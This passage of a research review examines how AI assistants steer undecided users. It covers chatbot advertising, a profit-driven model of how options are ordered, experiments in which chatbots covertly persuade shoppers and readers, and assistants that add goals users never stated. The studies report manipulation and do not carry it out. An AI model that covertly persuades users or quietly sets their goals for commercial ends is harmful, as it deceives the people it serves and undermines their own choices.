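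*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) has the closest measurement. It uses 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, each with two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option (fulfilment and stability, in that example), and human checkers accepted 92% of a sample of its labels. The researchers sorted the values into four groups and had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash choose an option in every dilemma. They scored each group by the share of dilemmas it won against each of the other three groups, averaged across the three.

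All three models chose "Benevolence & Connection" least often. "Exploration & Growth" beat it overall in every model, and also beat "Security & Stability". Exploration did about as well as "Achievement & Impact", the heading closest to productivity, and only DeepSeek's model clearly put achievement above security. So the models leaned towards the self and away from other people, but not necessarily towards work, since a walking holiday would probably count as exploration.

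The models also had to pick one of two options without explanation, whereas an assistant replying to the woman can mention both. Chen and colleagues treated each option as expressing a single value, although someone might stay in a small town as much for a parent as for stability. They didn't compare the models with a human adviser either, so their figures don't show that a friend would have chosen differently.

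Users may also show a lean after a conversation in which the AI recommends nothing. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers with real dilemmas, including one about whether to take a better-paid job in another city. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models to help people reason without recommending an action or promoting any value. A control group read a fixed, AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

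Everyone then filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to any of the three models shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points, on a six-point scale, towards values concerned with their own interests and away from values concerned with others (*d* between 0.37 and 0.51). Most of the shift was in self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

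The experiment doesn't show what the models did to cause this. Talking a problem through with anyone might have a similar effect, since the control group read instead of talking. But a short-lived shift could still matter to someone who chooses a plan before the conversation ends.

### People who want to get things done

A lean towards productivity would suit many people. During one week in December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries for Anthropic's survey. A classifier then grouped them by the one thing each most wanted from AI. The largest group, 18.8%, wanted "professional excellence", which means being more effective and spending more time on meaningful work. Another 8.7% wanted help to build a business. If the woman belongs to either group, the twelve-week plan may be close to what she wanted.

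But productivity was sometimes a means to something else. Many respondents talked about it first, but when the interviewer asked what it would make possible, they talked about life outside work. Wanting to automate email turned out to be about time with family, and a worker in Colombia was pleased that AI had made it possible to cook with a parent one Tuesday. Overall, 11.1% of respondents were placed in the category for freeing time for relationships, rest and leisure, and 9.7% in the category for financial independence. An assistant that acted on their first answers would have made some of these people more efficient at work, and they might have filled the time saved with more work.

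The survey can't show whether the follow-up question uncovered existing wants or created new ones. Its respondents also already found Claude useful enough to keep using, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their concerns. Still, their answers changed after one more question, which is a reason not to treat a first request for productivity as final.

Finishing tasks can also help people discover what they care about. The woman may complete two modules, then notice that she puts off the third every evening but stays up late on the side project, because she likes making things and doesn't much like the subject. She would have struggled to learn that just by thinking about it in June. Small tasks with a clear end are useful here because she can try one with little effort and compare it with the next.

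This only works if she is free to treat the result as information. If she drops the course after two modules because she now knows she doesn't want that career, she has answered part of the question she brought to the assistant, but a measure of completed tasks would record only two modules out of twelve.

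## What happens when suggestions are chosen for revenue

The plan for the woman's three free months includes a course. If a college paid for its course to appear in plans like hers, the company running the assistant would have a reason to favour those plans even if they didn't bring users back or help them finish anything.

The amount a college would pay to show someone its offer depends on how close that person is to a decision. Suppose the college earns $300 in profit from each student (the numbers are invented). Showing the offer to someone who enrolled elsewhere yesterday is worth nothing, because she will ignore it. For someone who has never thought of studying, the offer might raise the chance of enrolling by one in a thousand, which makes it worth 30 cents. For someone comparing three courses tonight, it might raise the chance by one in twenty, which makes it worth $15.

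OpenAI's finance chief applied this reasoning to ChatGPT in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. Friar (2026) wrote that people come to ChatGPT "to decide what to do next", and that relevant options are valuable to people close to a decision, as long as the options are useful and clearly labelled.

This is partly reassuring, because a person with no goal is worth only the 30 cents. But it also gives a company a motive to move her towards the $15. The twelve-week plan moves her that way even though it contains no advertising, because she arrived with free time and left with courses to compare. There is no public evidence that any company trains its assistant for this purpose.

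### The intention economy

In an article published on 30 December 2024, Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge call a market in what people are about to want or do an "intention economy". Social media companies sell advertisers a share of a user's attention. According to the University of Cambridge, Chaudhary and Penn describe the intention economy as the attention economy "plotted in time". When people tell an assistant about their plans, the company running it can use what they write to forecast their next decision, influence it, and sell that influence in advance.

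In a statement that SciTechDaily reprinted, Chaudhary warns that companies could "sell our desires before we have even fully comprehended what they are", which applies directly to people with undefined goals. Penn adds in the same statement that these developments are not necessarily bad.

The article is a forecast based on documents, and the market it describes did not yet exist. Its method, according to a passage quoted in the Mac users' forum post *LLMs, Chatbots*, was a close reading of technical and critical literature, including unpublished papers. Inquirer's *AI-driven 'intention economy' might manipulate user decisions* reports one piece of evidence, OpenAI's 2023 request for "data that expresses human intention". That wording fits the forecast, but a developer also needs such data to build a model that understands instructions. Shorenstein Center's *From Attention Merchants to Intention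 Architects* goes further and imagines companies trading in the questions people are about to ask, which is also speculation.

### Advertising in chatbots

Part of the forecast is now easier to check because chatbots carry advertising. In late 2024, the AI search company Perplexity began testing *sponsored follow-up questions*, which let advertisers pay to add a question to those it already suggested at the end of its answers. Perplexity said its own system, not the advertiser, would write the answer.

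That rule stops payment from influencing the answer, but not the choice of suggested question. If the woman clicked "Which certificates do employers value most?" below her plan, she could get an accurate, impartial reply, but the question would still presuppose that she wanted a certificate.

ChatGPT's advertising grew quickly in 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI builds ads sales org while merchant feed role stays unfilled* reports that OpenAI began accepting advertisers on 6 February with a minimum commitment of $200,000. It opened a self-service system to all American businesses on 5 May. By late August, advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), compared with the $20 billion or more that Friar reported for the whole company in 2025. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system and it covered 89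 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Only people on the Free and Go plans see ads, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026).

In ChatGPT, a separate language model that OpenAI calls the orchestrator summarises the conversation, works out what the user might want to buy and writes search queries to find matching ads. In one example in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand's new products. The orchestrator might search for shoes suitable for a hiking trip, although the user never connected the two. An auction then picks the winning ad and sets the price. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* reports that the highest bid can lose if another ad seems more relevant.

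AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* lists OpenAI's five advertising principles. One is "answer independence", meaning that ads don't influence what ChatGPT says. Another puts users' trust and experience above revenue. OpenAI also says it keeps ads out of sensitive conversations, such as those about a user's own mental health. Asad Awan, who leads the product, told AdExchanger that the company isn't using ads to keep people on ChatGPT longer, in line with its earlier statement about time spent.

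The system is meant to wait until a user's goal is clear, and OpenAI treats showing no ad as a normal result. These rules suit an undecided person in principle, but they rest on the assumption in OpenAI's August announcement that "People come to ChatGPT with clear goals". The woman had no clear goal, yet by the end her conversation contained a detailed plan for earning a certificate. The orchestrator would presumably treat that as interest in courses, even though the assistant was the first to mention them. Answer independence keeps ads from shaping the plan, but the plan can still create the demand that the ads then meet.

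Ads can also appear when a user shows no sign of wanting to buy. OpenAI's example is someone who asks how to format a CV and sees an ad for a design tool. With personalisation on, the system also draws on earlier chats, so an ad for shoes a user once showed interest in might appear days later in a conversation about a work email.

OpenAI already infers people's intentions and earns money from them, much as Chaudhary and Penn predicted. It shows advertisers totals such as clicks and spending, but not the conversations or the inferred intentions. There is no public evidence that it changes people's plans for an advertiser's benefit. The ads may not sell very well, and Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* questions whether they give advertisers enough value.

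Two later changes make it harder for users to tell ads from answers. ChatGPT's first ads sat in shaded boxes, but AdExchanger's *So Begins ChatGPT's Endless Ad Iterations; YouTube Affiliates With AliExpress* reports that OpenAI removed the shading, the prominent "Sponsored" wording and then the box, leaving text that looks more like an ordinary reply. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which are business-funded chatbots that users can talk to after clicking an ad. Answer independence covers ChatGPT's own replies, but a sponsored agent represents the business.

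AI companies have taken different positions on advertising. Anthropic made fun of chatbot advertising in its 2026 Super Bowl commercials, one of which showed a therapist promoting a dating site to a man who wanted to talk to his mother. Google sells advertising around its AI search tools. For some of those searches, it gives advertisers a search term that approximates the user's intent instead of the user's exact words. Microsoft was already marking ads in its chatbot by 2024, according to *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024).

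### How far a choice of options can steer someone

A company can earn more from some choices than from others even without advertisements. In *Controlling the Conversation*, Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) worked out how much an assistant can gain just by deciding which options to present and in what order. They did much of the work at Google Research and call it a theoretical exercise. They note that a company's separate objective could be safety or diversity as well as money.

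Banchio and colleagues model a choice among *n* options, where option *i* is worth πᵢ to the company and *v*ᵢ to the user. The company knows what each option is worth to it, but neither side knows the user's values at the start. At each turn, the assistant divides the remaining options into groups, and the user senses the average value of each group and picks the group with the highest average. This continues until she has picked a single option. They prove that the company never needs to ask a more complicated question than "Do you want this one, or something else?"

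Here is an invented example with two users who have both typed "I have three free months. What should I do?"

| Option | Worth to the company | Worth to the first user | Worth to the second user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate course | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Guided retreat | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Coast walk | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose the assistant offers the first user a choice between the course and "something else". The course is worth 6 to her, and "something else" is worth 5 on average, because it covers both the retreat (worth 0) and the walk (worth 10). She takes the course and the company earns 10. She never finds out that the walk was worth 10 to her, so she has no reason to regret her choice.

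If the assistant offers her the retreat first, she turns it down because it is worth 0 to her and the other two average 8. She then compares the course with the walk and chooses the walk, and the company earns 1.

No order of questions can lead her to the retreat. At each turn she picks the group with the highest average value, so the average value of the remaining options never falls. Whatever she ends up with is therefore worth at least the average of all three options, which for her is 5.33. That rules out the retreat but not the course. Her freedom to choose protects her from below-average options but doesn't guarantee her the best one, and here steering leaves her 4 points out of 10 worse off than with her best option.

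The company can't tell the two users apart. If it always offers the course first, it earns 10 from the first user and 1 from the second. If it always offers the retreat first, these amounts are reversed. If it tosses a coin to decide which to offer first, it earns an expected 5.5 from either user, or 55% of the most it could have earned.

In general, the company opens with option *i* with a probability *p*ᵢ that satisfies

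*p*ᵢ + (1 − *p*ᵢ) · πₙ/πᵢ = γ

for every option it might open with. Here πₙ is what the company earns from its least profitable option, and γ is the share of its best possible earnings that it can guarantee. The first term covers the case where it opens with the right option, and the second covers the worst case, where it guesses wrong and ends up with the least profitable option. In the example, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. A fixed order might bring in only 10%, and almost nothing if the gap in profits were wider. The best random strategy always guarantees more than 1/(*n* − 1), which is over half with three options and over a tenth with eleven.

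In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares the fixed order to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish. Some diners take his advice, and the rest choose for themselves.

The case for randomising depends on the company knowing nothing about its users. If the company learned from its click records that nine users in ten were like the first one, always offering the course first would earn 9.1 on average, against 5.5 for the coin toss. Companies such as Baidu and ByteDance keep such records, so a real assistant might well use a fixed order.

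The user's ability to leave weakens the company's position. Banchio and colleagues show that if she might close the app when nothing appeals to her, and the company doesn't know how easily she would do so, it should sometimes list options side by side. In the example, the company shows all three options separately about 38% of the time, and its guarantee falls from 55% to 38%.

Leaving options out has the opposite effect. If the user knows nothing about the hidden options and accepts whatever she sees, the company does best by showing only the most profitable one. The first user could then end up with the retreat, which is worth nothing to her. This is uncomfortably close to the case of the woman who received a single plan, although she presumably knew that she could go for a walk. If users can sense that the hidden options are better and would leave to get them, hiding options never benefits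 the company.

Like Kleinberg's model, this one assumes that each option has a settled value to the user. The protection against below-average options would therefore be weaker for someone whose preferences form during the conversation.

### Buying with an assistant's help

Experiments with real shoppers show that steering happens in practice. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. A control group used ordinary online search. The other three groups had help from ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had told to steer people towards more expensive products within the budget.

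People who used an assistant spent more than the control group. The increase was largest with the customised ChatGPT, at more than one euro on average. The extra money didn't buy better products, judging by Amazon's user ratings, though these are a rough measure of T-shirt quality. The customised assistant sometimes openly encouraged shoppers to spend more. For example, it suggested that one shopper who wanted a black T-shirt "invest just a bit more" in something that would last longer.

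Zac and Gal report that participants did not detect the manipulation, even though those using AI trusted their source less and found the task harder than those using search. They attribute the extra spending to the assistants pointing people towards well-known brands, whereas Amazon's own search tends to favour best sellers, and to the slightly more positive language in the steering version.

People also spent more with ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini, which nobody had told to raise spending. Famous brands probably appear more often in training text, which would be enough to produce the effect without any commercial motive. A rule about sponsorship wouldn't help shoppers in this case, though they would lose the same money as if the suggestions were sponsored.

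A larger study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), separates the effect of an ad's position from the effect of persuasion. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of people would pick a sponsored book by chance. Some participants used a search page, and the others talked to one of five leading language models.

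| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| At the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

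The accuracy figures count anyone who noticed no bias as zero. Moving from search to a chatbot made little difference when the descriptions were neutral, but the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. If OpenAI keeps ads from influencing ChatGPT's answers, its ordinary ads should have an effect closer to that in the second row than the third. A sponsored agent that tries to make a sale is more like the fourth row, where the label reduced the effect by only 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

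Salvi and colleagues found that playing down the other books was more strongly linked to people's choices than praising the sponsored ones. The chatbots added caveats to the alternatives or described them briefly and flatly. An undecided person may not notice that a reply gave one option a dull half-sentence and another a full paragraph.

Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and people in the persuasion groups kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Their satisfaction suggests that the steering did them little harm, though it doesn't prove that the choice was theirs. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of two decades, so even a randomly sponsored book had a fair chance of being good.

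### From T-shirts to a summer

The shoppers in both studies already knew they wanted a T-shirt or a book. They were undecided about which one and, in the clothing study, how much to spend, so these experiments show how an assistant can influence a choice within a goal. Neither study involved an open-ended choice, such as what to do with a summer, and each session was a single occasion with little at stake. Someone deciding how to use three months and her savings might take longer, ask her friends and discount advice from a company that stood to gain.

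One experiment suggests that people don't always discount commercially motivated advice about money. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome didn't weaken the effect, and paid human advisers were less persuasive than the chatbot. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share choosing it by more than 20 percentage points. The study had 3,700 participants (University of Bayreuth, 2026), but the funds were fictional.

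*ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* cites an estimate that only 2.1% of ChatGPT conversations concern products that people can buy. But people can make a large decision through a series of small purchases. The woman might never decide to change careers. She might pay $40 for the first module because it is cheap and the assistant recommended it, then buy the second because she has finished the first.

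## How users take up suggestions and how much of the goal they supply

People who bring a task to an assistant mostly keep control of what the task is for. The best measurement of this is in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* by Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that wrote *DiscoverLLM*. Their program, CoTrace, identifies who supplied each part of a conversation's goal. They use the term *goal-shaping* for adding, changing or removing any part of that goal.

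### Tracing a goal to whoever supplied it

CoTrace represents a goal as an outcome and a list of requirements. The outcome might be a full-day itinerary for Manhattan, with an afternoon plan as a smaller goal inside it. "Include a rest stop after lunch" is a requirement because anyone can check whether the finished itinerary has one. A requirement counts only if someone in the conversation has stated it or treated it as binding. Advice and anything introduced with "maybe" or "ideally" don't count.

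Language models do the tracing. They split each message into single actions, such as a request or a draft, and label each action as shaping the goal, executing it, or neither. They then link every requirement to the action that created it and to any later action that revised or cancelled it. Lastly, they score the influence *I*(*a* → *r*) of each action *a* on each requirement *r*. An action that deals with the requirement directly scores 4 or 5, one that only provides context for it scores 1 to 3, and an unrelated one scores 0. The contribution of speaker *p* to requirement *r* in role *ρ* (shaping or executing) is

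*M*(*p*, *ρ*, *r*) = Σ *I*(*a* → *r*), summed over the actions *a* that *p* performed in role *ρ*

Adding these scores across all the requirements gives each side's share of the shaping and of the executing.

In an invented example, a man asks an assistant to plan a day out in New York with his parents. The assistant drafts an afternoon with three museums, and he replies, "Add somewhere to sit down after lunch." His reply created the requirement, so it scores 5 for shaping. The draft prompted his reply and might score 3, but drafting is execution, so those points go towards the assistant's executing score, and the assistant scores zero for shaping this requirement.

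One of the researchers checked more than 160 items at each stage and agreed with 92% to 97% of them. When the team deliberately corrupted up to 30% of the program's labels, the assistants' share of the shaping changed by less than one percentage point.

The choice of judge matters more. GPT-5.2, which made most of the judgements, traced 37% of requirements to the assistant. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, traced 77% to it and found 2.7 times as many requirements. Larger models agreed with GPT-5.2 more often, so the small model may be a poor judge. Still, the percentages depend on what the judge counts as a separate requirement.

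### Who shaped the goals in 638 conversations

Kim and colleagues ran CoTrace on 638 of people's conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, of which 293 were about writing, 177 about programming, 92 about data analysis and 76 about planning. Depending on the type of task, the assistants did 11% to 26% of the goal-shaping and 96% to 99% of the execution.

The assistants rarely set the overall aim, but they contributed more to the smaller goals and most to individual requirements. They supplied 33% of the requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis, where they eventually added more than the users. Their requirements tended to be practical details such as technical constraints and checks for correctness, while users more often supplied broader aims.

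This is the strongest evidence that assistants don't generally choose people's goals for them. Most of these users arrived with a purpose, and the assistant filled in details, like the brand of milk, that many of them would have been happy to leave to it.

The shaping figures leave out some of the assistants' influence, because CoTrace counts a draft as execution even if it gives the user a new idea. This seems to happen often. The researchers sorted a random sample of 30 requirements that users had created and found that 18 were responses to something the assistant had produced or explained. For example, the man who asked for somewhere to sit wouldn't have done so if the draft had contained only one museum.

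The program also counts only requirements that the user or the AI puts into words. In a separate set of conversations with more autonomous agents, the agents supplied 5% of the requirements in writing tasks, 6% in data analysis and 18% in planning. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because agents often act without announcing a plan. If an agent picks a hotel near the station without saying so, the program misses that requirement, even though the agent has decided where the user will stay.

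The larger problem for this report is how the researchers selected the conversations. They kept only English conversations with at least eight messages and a single coherent topic, and only four kinds of task, which left out health, relationships and personal reflection. These choices are sensible for studying collaboration, but they exclude most people who arrive without a task. If the woman with three free months had sent one message, received her plan and closed the app, her conversation would have been too short to include.

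Even if she had stayed longer, CoTrace would probably have attributed the overall aim to her, because she asked for a way to spend three months. It would have counted "ends with a certificate" as one requirement among many, like the time of the daily check-in. But that requirement sets the purpose of her summer, so a finding that assistants mostly supply details is reassuring only when the details are minor.

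### When the user is vague

Kim and colleagues also ran simulations in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro played both the user and the assistant. The pairs worked on travel plans, data analysis and sections of academic papers. In one version, the researchers told the simulated user that it did "not fully know" what it wanted, and instructed it to treat its preferences as tentative, reveal them one at a time and sometimes ask for suggestions. In another, the simulated user steered the assistant with open questions and invitations to continue.

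| Simulated user | Requirements from the user | Requirements from the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.35% | 30.65% |
| Steers with open questions | 48.53% | 51.47% |
| Vague about preferences | 30.36% | 69.64% |

When the user was vague, the assistant supplied more than twice its usual share of the goal. In one session, the user said that two mathematical problems "might be relevant" to a related-work section. The assistant responded with several firm requirements, including that the section be a single flowing narrative without subheadings.

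The 39-point rise may be an overestimate. When the researchers measured two kinds of assistant separately, they found a rise of about 32 points for one that had to send a message before every action and about 18 points for one that could act without a message. Even the smaller rise is large and unlikely to be due to chance.

These users were language models instructed to be vague, and they may have been easier to lead than people. They also had a task and some rough preferences, so they were closer to someone who hasn't said everything they want than to someone with an undefined goal. The result probably shows the direction of the effect when a user supplies less, but not how far a real undecided person would let an assistant take over.

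Sessions with more requirements didn't produce better work; the correlation between the number of requirements and the quality of the result was −0.002. The finished work met 75% of the requirements the assistants introduced and 63% of those the users introduced. This gap was mostly because the assistants carried out 35% of their own requirements in the same turn as they introduced them. When that happens, the user first sees the idea already carried out, and has to ask the assistant to undo it if they object.

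### What people notice about their own part

The researchers then showed ten students the CoTrace analysis of their own conversations. Each student had used a chatbot to plan a day trip for visiting parents. The students rated their own contribution and the chatbot's from 1 to 5, explored the analysis, and rated both again.

| Contribution | Average change in rating | Average size of change, up or down |
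|---|---|---|
| The student's own execution | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| The chatbot's execution | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| The student's own goal-shaping | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| The chatbot's goal-shaping | −0.4 | 1.6 |

The paper's abstract describes a shift of nearly two points in perceived contributions, but that figure measures only the change in how students saw their own execution. On average, students came to think they had shaped slightly more of the goal than they first believed, and the chatbot slightly less. This fits the results from the 638 conversations.

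The survey's wording makes this less clear-cut. Its example of shaping a goal was setting constraints and preferences, and its example of executing one was "determining where to go or not to go". But many people would say that deciding where to go is a large part of deciding what kind of day to have. On that reading, the students realised they had made fewer of the day's real choices than they thought.

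Nine of the ten said the analysis had shown them something they hadn't noticed. One was surprised by how much the chatbot had decided without being told to, and another resolved to write more specific prompts. But one student objected that the program had given them no credit for choosing among the chatbot's options, which takes thought. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to the woman if she weighs up her plan before accepting it.

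Ten students are too few to support firm conclusions. The researchers acknowledge that the scores on the screen may have influenced the second ratings. The students also started with a destination and a list of the parents' preferences, so none of them had an undefined goal.

Each student also planned a trip with another student. In these pairs, one person's share of the shaping ranged from 7% to 100%, so a friend can take over a plan completely. With the chatbot, the student's share stayed between 36% and 92%. But a friend's influence was easier to notice. Students said their friends challenged their ideas and made them consider someone else's tastes, and some said they thought harder than they did with the chatbot.

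### Why a suggestion tends to stay

People may keep a suggestion because changing it takes effort. A *default* is the option that applies unless a person chooses otherwise. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an organ donation experiment in which 82% of people agreed to donate when that was the default and 42% did when it wasn't. When people had to choose, 79% agreed. In another case, 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan that was already selected for them, compared with 50% when it wasn't.

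Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* summarises a meta-analysis of 58 experiments with 73,675 people. On average, a default shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations. This is a large effect for such a small change, though it varied widely between studies.

The true average is probably lower because of *publication bias*, the tendency of journals to publish studies that find an effect more readily than studies that don't. If a hypothetical 20 unpublished experiments had found no effect, including them with equal weight would lower an average of 0.68 to about 0.5. Researchers can't count unpublished studies directly, so they have to estimate what is missing to correct for this bias. *The Limits of Defaults* reports that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects than the early studies did.

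The comparison with assistants is also imperfect. An employee is enrolled in the retirement plan without doing anything, but the woman has to act every day to follow the suggestion, and if she does nothing she simply has three free months. Defaults better explain why she might leave the assistant's plan unchanged once she has accepted it, since the course, the side project and the check-ins all stay unless she removes them.

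People seem to leave AI drafts mostly alone. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals as a rating, as notes or as a paragraph. A language model wrote up each view, and the researchers asked people to edit the text until it reflected what they thought. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and the edited versions were typically about 96% the same as the originals. The participants weren't indifferent, since their median confidence in their views was 74 out of 100. Some presumably left a paragraph alone because it was already right.

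A tool's design can make this more likely. According to *Think Before You Accept* (2026), most commercial AI writing tools let users accept suggestions in a batch. A twelve-week plan works similarly, because a user who replies with a single "looks good" accepts a career direction along with a timetable.

A suggestion can also be an *anchor*, a starting point from which people adjust too little, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's students did when they priced their bets. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* reports three laboratory experiments on this effect. In two of them, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and their ratings moved towards a recommender system's predictions. The woman has much less to base her own opinion on than those viewers did. If twelve weeks feels like too much, she may cut the plan to eight weeks without asking whether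 she wants a plan at all.

People can even defend choices they never made. In experiments on *choice blindness*, a researcher secretly replaces the option a person picked with one they turned down. Many people don't notice and explain why they prefer the replacement. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) applies this method to AI replies. Fifty people compared pairs of replies and wrote down the reasons for their preferences. In some trials, the researchers presented the rejected reply as the one the participant had chosen.

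The effect is a reason to be careful with explanations that people give after a choice, although choosing between two short texts matters far less than choosing a career, and people would surely notice if someone swapped their job. If the woman gives good reasons for wanting a certificate, she may have worked them out after the plan appeared. The same caution applies to approval, since Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could undermine their own judgement.

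### Writing with a one-sided assistant

Experiments with writing assistants show more directly how suggestions affect what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For half of these people, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half that it is bad.

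People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue for the assistant's side, and the two groups' posts differed by about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.5). Convenience explained part of this, because the effect was larger among people who finished quickly. But the effect persisted among people who spent four to six minutes on a task that took about six on average.

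In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant had argued that social media is good for society agreed that it is, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Both assistants shifted people's opinions (*d* = 0.22 for the positive one and 0.19 for the negative one), but less than half as much as they shifted the posts.

Few people noticed. When the assistant's side matched their own view, only 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced. When it didn't, 30% did.

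Jakesch and colleagues didn't record people's opinions before the task, which leaves some doubt about how much those opinions changed. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues did so in a follow-up published in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the experiment. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking, either alone or with GPT-4 suggestions that favoured one side. The opinions of those who got suggestions moved towards that side, while the opinions of those who wrote alone didn't move.

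In the same team's other experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those who used a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. Reading the assistant's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words.

Warnings made no difference, whether people saw them before or after writing. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying "nothing helped". A label such as "this plan may favour courses" might therefore do little for the woman.

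These results probably exaggerate the effect of an ordinary assistant. The researchers built a strong bias into the suggestions and measured only short-term effects. People also know more and have more to lose when planning their own lives than when forming opinions about fracking. On the other hand, the woman has not stated a position, so suggestions may sway her more easily.

### From "What do I think?" to "Do I agree?"

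In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how suggestions have this effect by having 19 people write the social media post with a one-sided assistant. They then played each session back to the writer and asked what they had been thinking at each point.

The suggestions arrived within a second or two of a pause, often before the writer had decided what to say next. Writers stopped working out their own view and began to judge the assistant's. One said it was easier to read a sentence and "decide if I agree with it" than to come up with one. Many accepted anything that didn't contradict them. "For me, suggestions are more like a default," another said. A third read every suggestion in full at first, but after about four sentences began accepting them without reading to the end.

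One writer had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news and harassment, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". That standard is easy to meet. Suggesting a certificate to the woman would also meet it, because it wouldn't contradict anything she has said.

The writers still felt in control because they could reject or edit every suggestion. But Bhat and colleagues point out that the writers couldn't choose which ideas the assistant showed them. Similarly, the user in Banchio's model chooses freely, but only from the options a company presents.

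Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 of the writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, so this part of the study doesn't independently confirm that experiment's findings. People with an assistant took 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading suggestions. They wrote more about the topics their assistant favoured, such as global connections for the positive assistant and addiction and bullying for the negative one. As a group, they covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

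Suggestions can also help. One of the 19 writers said they would never have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions. But people stop looking for their own ideas when they get one this way.

### People who resist

In the 2023 experiment, about one in four people with an assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and on average people wrote 63% of their sentences without its help. They accepted fewer suggestions when these conflicted with their own views.

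Three of Bhat's 19 writers found the assistant constantly intrusive. One, a trained writer, typed quickly so that it wouldn't have time to interrupt. Another noticed that the suggestions were suspiciously positive and argued against them. This writer's opinion stayed the same, but the suggestions still determined what the writer argued about.

People also resist suggestions outside the laboratory. Some ChatGPT users complained about its teaser endings or looked for an instruction that would stop its closing offers. Most people probably wouldn't go to that trouble, but many ignore suggestions, as ByteDance found with its opening questions.

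People also usually keep their own answers when they have them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces was more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. When the AI disagreed, they switched in about 33% of trials. They had reason to keep their answers, because the AI was biased.

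However, these participants had answered before they saw the AI's answer, so they had something to compare it with, as did the writers who argued back. Weaker initial views seem to offer less protection against the AI's influence. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), detailed AI answers changed people's beliefs more than brief ones, and how confident the AI sounded mattered more to people whose initial beliefs were weak.

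The woman has no first answer to return to, but she could still dislike the plan as soon as she reads it, as the couple did with four of their colour cards. She is more likely to do so if the plan is plainly wrong for her, such as a course in a subject she hates, than if it is sensible but doesn't quite suit her.

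## How following suggestions can change what a person wants

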